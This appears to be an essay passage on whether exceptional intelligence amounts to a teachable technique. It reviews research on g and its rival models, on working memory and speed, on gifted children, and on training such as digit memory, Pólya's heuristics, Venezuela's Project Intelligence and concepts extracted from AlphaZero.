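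The prediction about families is also hard to test. One participant asserted that most intellectual ability had spread from teachers to students rather than from parents to children. Another replied that teachers may pick students who are already clever and pass on nothing special. A third thought this would require teachers to spot talent far better than IQ tests do. None of them gave data. Evidence from families is just as hard to interpret, because parents pass on books and habits as well as genes.

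Genetics offers a cleaner comparison because parents pass on one of their two copies of each stretch of DNA at random, so the genetic differences between siblings resemble random assignment in an experiment. Lee and Morris (2025) review research that uses this fact. Geneticists can add up the tiny effects of many DNA differences into a genetic score that partly predicts a child's IQ. When they also account for the parents' genetic scores, the child's own genetic score keeps about 80 percent of its apparent effect. So genes do influence IQ, and IQ is more than a label given to people after they achieve something. But this research doesn't test the prediction about Newton, which concerned inventions rather than test scores.

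### When a disposition explains something

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep, and he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. His answer only restates what he was asked to explain. Saying that Newton invented calculus because he had the ability to invent such things is circular in the same way.

A disposition, such as a drug's power to cause sleep, explains an event when people can detect it separately from that event and use it to predict others. If a patient swallows two pills and falls asleep, learning that one contained a sleeping drug identifies the likely cause and predicts what that pill will do to the next patient. IQ often meets both conditions. A girl's score on vocabulary and puzzle tests at 11 can help to explain her exam results at 16, because nobody used the exam to work out the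 score. Newton's IQ can't explain his achievements in this way, because he never took an intelligence test and people infer his IQ from those achievements.

Even a good explanation of this sort leaves out the mechanism. For opium, chemists isolated morphine, and biologists later found the brain receptors it binds to. Komponisto wanted a similar account of the mechanism behind Newton's ability.

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends intelligence as an ordinary concept, like strength. People who do well on the verbal part of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, usually do well on the math part, just as people with a strong right hand usually have a strong left hand, and the two correlations are about equally strong. According to the essay, AI researchers used to mock the idea of intelligence by comparing it to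 the belief that cars are made of horsepower and that, with enough of it, nobody needs to understand pistons or spark plugs. The essay argues that these researchers were wrong, because OpenAI succeeded by building a "giant blob of intelligence" without much expert knowledge of language.

IQ is comparable to horsepower. Horsepower helps predict which of two cars will climb a hill faster, but an engineer cannot install it without an engine. OpenAI's success is consistent with this, because the company had a network design and a written training procedure before it made the network bigger.

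### Two arguments that share a premise

The commenter dxu doubted komponisto's view that high IQ is little more than speed and memory. Speed and memory help a mind run an algorithm, dxu argued, but the algorithm has to come from somewhere, and nobody taught Newton one for inventing calculus. High IQ must therefore include something else, perhaps skill at recognising patterns. dxu mentioned Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test in which people work out which shape is missing from a grid. It is hard to imagine anyone solving these puzzles by speed and memory alone.

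Komponisto replied that dxu was really agreeing with the original argument, and set it out in numbered steps. A third commenter, Quill_McGee, then set out the opposing argument in the same way:

| Komponisto | dxu, as summarised by Quill_McGee |
|---|---|
| People say that Newton invented calculus because of his high IQ. | People say that Newton invented calculus because of his high IQ. |
| High IQ is only speed and memory. | |
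| Speed and memory do not suffice to invent calculus. | Speed and memory do not suffice to invent calculus. |
| So high IQ is a poor explanation. | So high IQ is more than speed and memory. |

These three statements cannot all be true: high IQ enabled Newton to invent calculus, high IQ is only speed and memory, and speed and memory are not enough to invent calculus. Komponisto and dxu both accept the third, but Komponisto rejects the first and dxu rejects the second. Either choice removes the contradiction, so logic alone cannot show who is right.

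One could also consistently reject the statement they share. If every healthy human brain already runs the same general method, extra speed and memory might have been all that Newton needed. This fits komponisto's other remarks surprisingly well. The method would explain how people can do mathematics at all, while speed and memory would explain why Newton got further than other people. But then the technique would not be unique to Newton, and reading him would be no better a way to find it than studying anyone else.

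Quill_McGee proposed using "high IQ" for whatever enables people to do things like invent calculus. That would settle the matter by definition, but IQ would again name the ability without explaining it. If IQ means what the tests measure, evidence can help decide whether it is only speed and memory.

### How psychologists calculate g

People who score above average on one kind of mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look very different. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern early in the twentieth century. He explained it with a general factor, or g, a statistical quantity that summarises how far people's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

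The calculation starts from correlations. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Suppose that a large group of people take four tests, with these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

Nobody can observe g directly, but psychologists can estimate a test's correlation with g, called its loading, from the correlations between tests. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlation of matrices with vocabulary (0.56) by that of matrices with arithmetic (0.48), then dividing by that of vocabulary with arithmetic (0.42), cancels the vocabulary and arithmetic loadings and leaves the square of the matrices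 loading. The result is 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit memory.

Four loadings reproduce all six correlations, which would be impossible for most sets of six numbers. One quick check is to split the four tests into two pairs, in each of the three possible ways, and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman treated this kind of regularity as evidence for a general factor.

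In real data, two verbal tests usually correlate more closely than g alone would predict, so modern models include narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, with g above them. The square of a test's loading on g is the share of the differences in people's scores that g accounts for. In the example, this share averages 43.5 percent. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical range for real intelligence tests. An IQ score combines a person's results on a whole battery of tests, so it is a practical estimate of g.

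### Four models that fit the same correlations

Spearman thought the tests correlate because they all depend on one cause, but psychologists have disagreed about what that cause might be. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations*, Spearman thought of g as mental energy, and later researchers proposed mental speed or working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and manipulate at once. All three are closer to hardware than to a technique, so g could have a single cause without there being any instructions to write down.

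In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to imitate test scores and showed that correlations between such scores do not require a single cause. He concluded that Spearman's data were consistent with a general ability, but equally consistent with there being none.

A modern version of his example gives each person 1,000 independent dice, each standing for one small mental process. Each test uses its own random 500 of the dice, and a person's score is their total. On average, two tests share 250 dice. The shared dice account for half of the variation in each score, so the correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Nearly all pairs of tests have correlations between 0.47 and 0.53, even though no die represents general ability. If there are ten tests, only about one die in a thousand is used in all of them.

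The model can also reproduce the table of four tests exactly if matrices use 64 percent of the dice, vocabulary 49 percent, arithmetic 36 percent and digit memory 25 percent. Two tests that use shares p and q of the dice have a share pq in common, so their expected correlation is pq/√(pq), or √(pq). For matrices and vocabulary that is √(0.64 × 0.49), or 0.56. The other five correlations also match. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find the same loadings as before, from 0.8 down to 0.5. In this model a loading is the test's correlation with the total of all 1,000 dice. People with a high g have many good processes, and need not have one especially good process that they use for everything.

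Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the theory, and *Measuring mental capacity* later showed how to fit it to real scores. The later paper calls Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, describes the supposed debate as mostly a long series of attacks on Spearman by Thomson and his supporters, but this criticism doesn't affect the models' mathematical equivalence.

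In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, that abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a child who knows more words remembers what she reads more easily. In a simplified version, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other ability's final level. A child with a limit of 100 for both memory and vocabulary reaches about 133 in both. If her memory limit were 120 instead, she would reach about 155 in memory and 139 in vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally among children and are unrelated, the final abilities still correlate at 0.47, so the general factor appears during childhood without any general cause at the start.

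Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that the theory distinguishes between specialised processes and executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, which many kinds of task require. A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle share few specialised processes, but both need executive ones, so their scores correlate. Two verbal tests share both kinds, so their scores correlate more closely. On this theory, g summarises people's test performance, as an average grade summarises a school report, and does not cause it.

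Lee and Morris think genetics may help to choose between the models. In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues found 27 places in human DNA that affected all the mental tests in their study in the same direction. If one general ability lies behind every test, anything that improves that ability should improve performance on all of them. But in the dice model, a gene that changed a single die would affect every test in a set of five only about one time in 32.

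But one gene can affect many processes. Many of the DNA differences most closely associated with IQ affect how the nervous system develops or how neurons connect. A gene that slightly improved the connections between neurons might improve hundreds of Thomson's processes at once. In van der Maas's model, a gene that helped one ability would eventually help the others too. So the finding is good evidence for shared biological causes, though Lee and Morris warn that the volunteers in such studies are not typical of the population. It is not much evidence that the tests share a mental procedure.

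More basically, g cannot reveal whether a single technique exists because it is a statistic about differences between people. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that in the usual theory of g, this statistic is interpreted as an ability inside each person. If everybody used the same general technique equally well, it would add nothing to the differences between their scores, and no analysis of test correlations could detect it. If nobody had such a technique, shared hardware or overlapping processes could still produce a strong g. The correlations do support generality in the weaker sense that whatever makes people good at one kind of short mental test usually makes them better at other kinds too.

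### Speed, memory and brain size

Komponisto's description of high IQ resembles an older theory in psychology. Anderson (2017), in *Binet’s Error*, describes research from the 1970s onwards that compared minds with computers. The researchers supposed that everyone solves a simple task with essentially the same algorithm, and that people with higher IQs have faster processors. To test this, they needed tasks so easy that knowledge and cleverness would hardly matter.

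One of these tasks measures inspection time. A screen briefly shows two vertical lines joined at the top, and the viewer says which is longer, taking as long as they need to answer. The experimenter shortens the display until the viewer starts making mistakes. The viewer's inspection time is the shortest display time that still allows reliable answers. Working-memory tests are more demanding. In a typical one, people solve small sums while trying to remember a list of words or letters.

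The table shows how closely these measures relate to intelligence. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, collect the figures for working memory from earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?* reports a meta-analysis of inspection time by Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler. The figure for brain volume comes from Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. The last column is the square of the correlation, or the share of variation the two measures have in common.

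| Measure | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| Working memory, 14 data sets, allowing for measurement error | 0.72 | 52% |
| Working memory, a later reanalysis | 0.85 | 72% |
| Inspection time, 92 studies | 0.30 | 9% |
| Inspection time, corrected for measurement error and narrow samples | 0.51 | 26% |
| Brain volume, 86 studies | 0.24 | 6% |

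The correlations for inspection time are actually negative, because people with higher IQs need less time. Adding up the percentages would be wrong, since people with good working memories also tend to be quick.

Brain volume is the simplest measure of hardware and the weakest predictor of IQ. Pietschnig and colleagues pooled data on more than 26,000 people and analysed them in many reasonable ways. Most analyses gave a correlation with IQ in the mid-0.20s, and the full range was 0.10 to 0.37. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score, on average, about 3.6 points above the mean.

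Even so, the relationship between brain volume and IQ is probably causal. Lee and Morris report that the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ. They also describe a genetic comparison in which all 24 of the DNA sites most clearly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of 243 sites linked to IQ shifted brain volume in the same direction. We would expect this if larger brains raise IQ and IQ also has many other causes. Larger studies have since found a weaker pattern, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

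The figures for speed are higher, but they still leave most of the differences in intelligence unexplained. Schubert et al. (2022) put the overlap between a typical measure of speed and a measure of intelligence at up to 10 percent, but at about 20 to 50 percent when researchers combine many reaction-time tasks. Some of this overlap may not reflect speed. Anderson reports the objection that reaction-time tasks require people to respond quickly without making too many mistakes, so high scorers may have found a better strategy. Critics have made a similar point about inspection time. If they are right, people are not all running the same algorithm, and the comparison with faster chips doesn't work.

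Anderson still thinks speed limits adult intelligence, but he denies that it explains how children become more capable as they grow. Early psychologists measured a child's "mental age", the age at which an average child gets the same score, and calculated IQ by dividing it by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. An eight-year-old with a mental age of 10 has an IQ of 125, while a child of twelve and a half with the same mental age has an IQ of 80. If the two differed only in how fast they had developed along the same path, they should think alike. Anderson cites older studies in which children matched in this way had different strengths and weaknesses. So, at least in childhood, extra years of development do not simply make a slower mind work like a faster one.

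Working memory is the best candidate for komponisto's view. An early and influential study found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning, and its title described reasoning ability as little more than working-memory capacity. But Hagemann and colleagues point out that the study measured reasoning partly with arithmetic word problems, such as finding the average length of a working day, and working memory partly with calculations such as 8/4. People who are good at arithmetic would do well on both kinds of test.

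Working memory also differs from RAM, which holds a computer's data while a program runs. In one common test, people repeat a string of digits in order. In another, they repeat it backwards, which requires them to rearrange the digits as well as store them. The backward test's loading on intelligence is almost twice as high. Another study found that simple storage predicted nothing about reasoning once researchers had accounted for working memory. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, a 2026 review, argues that the tests predict intelligence because they measure control of attention: keeping a goal in mind, resisting distraction and letting go of information that no longer matters. Psychologists also disagree about how to define working memory. In *We are talking about WM as a broad ability factor!*, Wilhelm, Thelen and Schmiedek (2025) reanalysed data that other researchers had used to separate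 working memory from "updating", the continual replacement of old information with new. They concluded that the data favoured other models.

Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory causes differences in reasoning. They asked 60 people to solve difficult matrix puzzles while doing one of four other tasks, which occupied different parts of working memory. People did worse when the extra task occupied the part that directs attention, and this effect accounted for 15 percent of the variation in their scores. In a second study, the same extra tasks accounted for 40 percent of the variation in tests of working memory itself. The difference suggests that the puzzles depend partly on working memory and partly on other things. Sixty people is a small sample for four conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Another way to test for a causal link is to train working memory, which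 has generally failed to raise intelligence scores.

A larger working memory might help with reasoning because it lets a person keep more parts of a problem in mind. If so, working memory should correlate more strongly with performance on harder puzzles, which contain more parts. Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2025), in *Past reflections, present insights*, reviewed the earlier studies and found that most had detected no significant increase. They then tested 543 people on matrix puzzles, which they ranked both by difficulty and by the number of rules needed to solve them. The correlation didn't rise as expected on either ranking. The amount of space in working memory therefore doesn't seem to explain its link to reasoning.

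The evidence therefore favours dxu on what IQ tests measure. High scorers are usually a little faster and can hold more in mind, but they also seem to be better at controlling how they use those abilities. This weakens komponisto's description of IQ more than it weakens the idea of a portable technique. If high scorers had only better hardware, there would be no technique to write down. But if part of their advantage lies in how they direct their attention or look for patterns, that part might be a procedure somebody could describe, although none of these correlations shows that anyone can. Whether extra time can make up for a small memory is a separate question.

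### What becomes of very able children

The figures so far come mostly from people in the ordinary range, and Newton was outside it. A more recent example of exceptional ability is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. *We're Not Platonists* mentions that he once scored 135 on an IQ test. The essay concludes that mental abilities must be closely related, since someone who stood out only for chess turned out to be in the top 1 percent for general ability. But it also concludes that the relationship has limits, because the best chess player in the world probably had a lower IQ than some professors at the local university.

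Psychologists have also tried to study high achievement by starting with very able children and seeing what they achieve as adults. In the 1920s Lewis Terman of Stanford University selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, and he followed them for the rest of his life. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys who scored too low on his tests to be included, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize for physics.

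The lack of Nobel laureates among Terman's 1,500 children is weak evidence against IQ, because the prize is so rare. Suppose that one child in 100,000 goes on to win a Nobel Prize, and that a very high IQ makes this 50 times more likely. Each of Terman's children then had one chance in 2,000. The expected number of winners in the group is 0.75, and the probability of having none is about 47 percent. A trait can therefore greatly improve someone's chances of a rare achievement and still be nearly useless for predicting who will manage it. *Low Base Rates Prevented Terman from Identifying Future Nobelists*, a 2019 paper that Gwern.net lists under its *‘high IQ’ tag*, makes the same argument in its title.

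The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers gave the SAT to children of 12 and 13, several years before they would normally take it. At that age, the SAT was hard enough to separate the top 1 percent from the top 0.01 percent, while on an ordinary school test both groups get nearly everything right.

In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later they held 681 patents between them, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, which is far above the rate for the general population but still a small minority of the group. Participants in the top quarter of the group were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate in science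 or obtain a patent. So there seems to be no threshold above which more ability stops helping, at least on average.

These findings support komponisto's opponent on the narrower question. A test taken at 13, long before any achievement, improves predictions about who will do original work, so ability partly explains why some people succeed and others don't. The tests still predict very loosely, and opportunity may account for some of the link between scores and later work, since a very high score can bring a child better teachers and more ambitious friends.

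In 2007, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 2,409 people from the top 1 percent, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. People with higher combined SAT scores were more likely to have creative achievements, and the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores helped to predict the field. Those with relatively high mathematical scores were more likely to obtain patents or become professors of science and engineering, while those with relatively high verbal scores were more likely to publish novels or become professors in the humanities. If one general technique produced all these achievements, some further difference in ability or interest must have led people to use it in different fields, and that difference was already visible at 13.

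## Experiments in teaching people how to think

If somebody could state a technique for thinking, other people should be able to learn it. Psychologists and teachers have tried to teach such techniques to pupils ranging from seventh graders to world chess champions. A successful course suggests that the technique can be written down and used by other people. Whether the technique is general depends on transfer, which means that pupils also improve on tasks they did not practise. Psychologists call transfer "far" when the new tasks differ greatly from the practised ones. A failed course is weaker evidence, since the teacher may have described a good technique badly.

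### Remembering eighty digits

Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. In May 1978 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began training a student, Steve Faloon (S.F. in their papers), to see whether practice could raise that number. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson remembers him as a thoroughly typical undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University.

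An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. If he got them all right, the next list was one digit longer; otherwise it was one digit shorter. After each attempt he described what he had been thinking. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that his span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives his eventual record as 82.

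At first, S.F. repeated the digits to himself, then tried setting aside a group or two of three digits. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit at 8 or 9 digits. On the fifth day he jumped past 10. He was a very good distance runner, and he had started to hear groups of digits as race times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added dates and ages for groups that could not be times, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After three months he could list 210 categories of running time, including 81 for the mile alone.

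Chase and Ericsson tested whether coding digits as running times explained their subject's long digit span. When they gave him lists that he could not turn into running times, his span fell by about 20 percent from its average at the time, 16 digits. When every group of digits could be a running time, it rose by more than 25 percent. They also wrote his rules into a computer program, which predicted with 90 percent accuracy how he would code a new list.

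The codes alone were not enough. Another volunteer used dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved about as quickly as S.F. at first, but she tried to keep all her codes in mind at once and never got beyond about 18 digits. S.F. went further because he also developed what the psychologists called a retrieval structure. Before each list, he decided how to divide it into groups of three or four digits, which made about 22 groups for an 80-digit list. He combined neighbouring groups into "supergroups", and later combined those into larger clusters. To recall the list, he went through this structure place by place, and each place reminded him of the code he had stored there. When he heard one group and had to name its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds if both were in the same supergroup and 10.1 seconds if they were not.

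S.F. had not enlarged his short-term memory. His span for consonants stayed the same, and he still never put more than four digits in a coded group. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, because the rest were already in long-term memory.

In 1980 the psychologists recruited a second runner, D.D., to see whether he could learn S.F.'s method. He learned it without trouble and could recall 68 digits after 286 sessions. People who aren't runners can use other codes. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a course designed for two young adults with ordinary spans, who learned to code digits as historical dates or concrete nouns and to place them along an imagined route. Competitors at memory championships use similar methods, and the best have recalled more than 400 digits read out at one per second.

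This is very good evidence that someone can write down an apparently superhuman ability and teach it to someone else. Both runners had essentially finished developing their systems within 100 hours, but they were still improving after 250, probably because they were getting faster at each step. The written account was also incomplete. Later experiments found that even expert runners who code 3526 as a race time can reliably recover only the first two digits, so S.F. and D.D. must have been noticing other patterns.

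Chess players have a similarly narrow kind of memory. A chess master can look at a position from a game for five or ten seconds and recall it almost perfectly, while a beginner remembers three or four pieces. If the pieces are placed randomly, the master does poorly too. *Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) argues more broadly that experts acquire skills that get around the basic limits of working memory.

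S.F.'s case complicates komponisto's division between technique and hardware, because it shows that what looks like better hardware can sometimes be a technique. S.F. had an ordinary memory, but by the end of his training his technique was so effective that anyone who met him would probably have concluded he was born with an extraordinary one. The technique did not help him remember letters, however.

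### Training working memory itself

Other psychologists hoped to improve working memory itself instead of finding ways around its limits. Since people with good working memories usually do well on intelligence tests, a larger working memory might help with almost everything.

The best-known exercise is the n-back task. A person hears a series of letters and responds when the current letter is the same as the one n places earlier. In the 2-back version, the third letter of K, R, K is a match. In a harder version, the person also tracks the positions of a square that moves around a screen. The task gets harder as the person improves. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that a few weeks of this training raised scores on matrix puzzles, which the participants had not practised.

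Many researchers tried to repeat the result. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. But a gain of that size is hard to interpret without a good control group. Volunteers who have spent weeks on "brain training" may expect to do better and so try harder, whereas a control group that stays at home has no such expectation.

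Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme published a meta-analysis of working memory training in 2016, with 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but the benefit on reasoning tests was close to zero in studies where the control group also did some kind of training. Later reviews have mostly reached the same conclusion. Working memory correlates with intelligence, but practising working memory tests has not reliably improved intelligence.

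Neither approach produced far transfer. S.F. learned an excellent technique that worked for only one task, and the people who trained on the n-back task mostly improved at similar tasks.

### Pólya's advice and the problem of choosing

George Pólya had already published the most obvious candidate for komponisto's technique. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter recommended his books *How to Solve It* and *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* as the best example they had seen of someone writing down their techniques.

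George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) divides problem solving into four stages: understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. Most of the advice is about making a plan. Pólya suggests looking for a related problem that is already solved, trying a special case, or working backwards from the goal. These are heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee an answer.

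One of his examples is finding the longest diagonal of a rectangular box, say one that is 3 units wide, 4 long and 12 high. Someone who is stuck might ask whether they know a similar problem with a similar unknown. Finding the diagonal of a rectangle is one such problem, and Pythagoras's theorem gives 5 for the diagonal of the box's floor, since 3² + 4² = 5². That diagonal and the height are the two shorter sides of another right-angled triangle, and the longest side is the diagonal of the box. Since 5² + 12² = 13², the box's diagonal is 13.

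Teachers adopted these ideas enthusiastically, but the results were disappointing. In 1979 the American mathematician Edward Begle reviewed research on mathematics teaching. He concluded that the value of a strategy depended so often on the particular problem and student that it was too simplistic to hope for one or a few strategies worth teaching to everybody.

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who became an education researcher, wanted to know why advice that professional mathematicians recognised as correct did so little for students. Part of his answer was that each of Pólya's heuristics is really a label for a whole collection of techniques. "Try a special case" is a good example. Suppose the problem is to find the sum

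1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n + 1)!

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The useful special cases are small values of n. The sums for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests that the answer is 1 − 1/(n + 1)!.

Now suppose the problem is to find how the roots of a polynomial change when its coefficients are reversed. A polynomial that is easy to factor works better here. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 are 2 and 3, and those of 6x² − 5x + 1 are 1/2 and 1/3, so reversing the coefficients seems to replace each root with its reciprocal. Someone who tries a general quadratic instead has to compare two complicated formulas. Both solutions follow Pólya's advice, but a student who has learned one of them may not know how to do the other. Schoenfeld thought students needed to learn these narrower techniques separately.

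Students also had to know when to use each method. Schoenfeld demonstrated this with integration, the part of calculus that deals with areas. Textbooks teach the methods of integration one at a time, so students can tell from the chapter which method a problem needs, but in an exam they have to choose. In 1978 Schoenfeld reported giving half of a calculus class a short guide to choosing among methods that everyone had already studied. These students did better on the test than the others, although they spent less time preparing for it.

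Schoenfeld then tried something similar with general problem solving. Seven university students worked through the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions. For four of them, he named five heuristics and arranged the problems so that each session concentrated on one. The other three saw the problems in a mixed order, with no discussion of heuristics. The first group improved much more. But during the final test, the experimenter regularly reminded them to look at their list of heuristics, so they did not have to remember to stop and reconsider what they were doing. Remembering to do this turned out to be a large part of the difficulty.

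Schoenfeld filmed more than a hundred attempts by students to solve unfamiliar problems in 20 minutes. In about 60 percent of them, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it. One pair had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle. They guessed that it was equilateral and spent the rest of the time calculating its area. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help them, they couldn't tell him. By contrast, a professional mathematician who had not worked on geometry for years considered many ideas that led nowhere, but he kept checking whether each was helping and soon dropped those that weren't.

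In his courses, Schoenfeld walked around while students worked in groups and asked them what they were doing, why, and what they would do with the result. At first most of them had no answer, but over time they began to ask each other these questions before he arrived. After such a course, students stuck stubbornly to their first idea in less than 20 percent of attempts. In another study, 11 students took an intensive month-long course in mathematical problem solving, and 8 others took a course in computer programming. The first group improved far more at mathematics problems, including some that did not closely resemble those in the course. Before the course they sorted problems by subject, such as problems about circles, and afterwards they more often sorted them by method of solution, as professors do.

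These studies were very small. Schoenfeld taught the students and designed the tests himself, and another teacher might not have had the same success. Even so, the studies suggest that people can be taught some of what good mathematicians do, including part of the skill of choosing what to do next. That skill was the main thing missing from Newton's explanation of the binomial series. Schoenfeld could reduce some of it to questions that fit on an index card, which is encouraging for komponisto.

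Schoenfeld's questions worked only together with dozens of narrower techniques and a lot of mathematical knowledge. A student who asks "How will this result help me?" can abandon a bad plan, but the question does not provide a better one. Schoenfeld's version of Pólya's method therefore looks more like a collection of techniques than a single one. What his students learned carried over to other mathematics problems, but there is no evidence that it made them better at law or medicine.

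### A ministry of intelligence

In 1979 Venezuela appointed Luis Alberto Machado as its first minister for the development of intelligence. According to the Context Institute, which admired his work, his book *The Right to Be Intelligent* immediately inspired a parody called *The Right to Be Stupid*. Machado planned to teach thinking to the entire population, beginning with infants, and he asked the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein to help run an experiment in schools. Herrnstein was interested but cautious. *Intelligence Project*, Tweedale's 1980 article in the *Harvard Crimson*, quotes him as warning of "some rather hard rocks in this stream of developing intelligence."

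Project Intelligence was a year-long course for seventh graders developed by researchers at Harvard, the technology company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and Venezuela's education ministry. It covered basic reasoning, language, verbal arguments, problem solving, decision making and inventive thinking. In one lesson on inventive thinking, pupils examined an everyday object and asked what each part was for and how they might improve it. Local teachers taught the lessons in Spanish.

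Herrnstein, Raymond Nickerson, Margarita de Sánchez and John Swets published the evaluation in 1986. About 900 pupils in Barquisimeto took part during the 1982–83 school year. Roughly half took the course, while the rest were in similar classes that had their normal lessons. Everyone took tests at the beginning and end of the year. Some tests covered the skills taught in the course, and others were standard tests of general ability.

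Both groups improved, as children usually do over a school year. On tests of the skills taught in the course, the pupils who took it gained about twice as much as the others. Their extra gain was about 0.4 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) on the Otis-Lennon test, a general test with many verbal questions, and about 0.1 (less than 2 points) on Cattell's Culture Fair test, which consists of puzzles with shapes. So the advantage was smaller on tests that were less like the lessons.

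Still, this result is more impressive than those from working-memory training. The pupils were ordinary children, the sample was large, and a gain of 6 points on a standard ability test is worthwhile. But the pattern suggests that the pupils mainly learned a collection of useful skills, some of which also help on standard tests, rather than one technique for all problems. Ordinary schooling may have a similar effect. In 1989, the psychologists Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen compared children of nearly the same age who were in different grades because of the cut-off date for starting school. By the end of the school year, the fifth graders scored more than 5 points higher on verbal IQ than the fourth graders.

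Nobody knows how long the Venezuelan gains lasted. The evaluation ended with the school year, and the government lost interest in the project after a change of power. No exact replication followed. A Spanish team later used some of the materials in a broader course and found substantial gains, including on Cattell's test. But their course also taught pupils to manage their own behaviour, so it is unclear which part helped.

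People who knew the project well disagreed about what it had achieved. A columnist in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, concluded that Machado had proved that schools can teach intelligence. Herrnstein later wrote *The Bell Curve* with Charles Murray, a book pessimistic about attempts to raise intelligence. In *Counter Intelligence*, Viadero (1995) notes the irony that Herrnstein disparaged his own project in *The Bell Curve*. The psychologist David Perkins, who also worked on the project, still believed that schools could teach people to be more intelligent, but he told Viadero that the gains from such programmes had been undramatic and sometimes short-lived.

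### Teaching grandmasters what a program knows

All these courses taught something a person already knew. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess in the same way, plays better than any human, so it may have learned things about chess that nobody has put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best players.

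AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to evaluate the position and suggest moves. The program also searches ahead through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it selected and some it rejected. They looked for a set of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network, that gave the selected continuation a higher weighted total than the rejected ones at every step. Many sets of weights can do this, so they used an optimisation method that favours solutions with very few nonzero weights. They called each solution a concept.

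As a simplified example, suppose the network represents each position with three numbers. The preferred continuation leads to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one leads to (2, 1, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 1, so they separate the two continuations using only the second number. That number might stand for something like long-term pressure on the enemy king, but the method doesn't show its meaning.

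Most concepts found in this way are useless or already familiar, and the researchers filtered them in several ways:

- They looked for concepts only in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points better, enough to score about 61 percent against the weaker one. Anything that separated the two was probably fairly advanced.
- They checked whether another program could learn the concept. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage, including the requirement that a suitable student exist, eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
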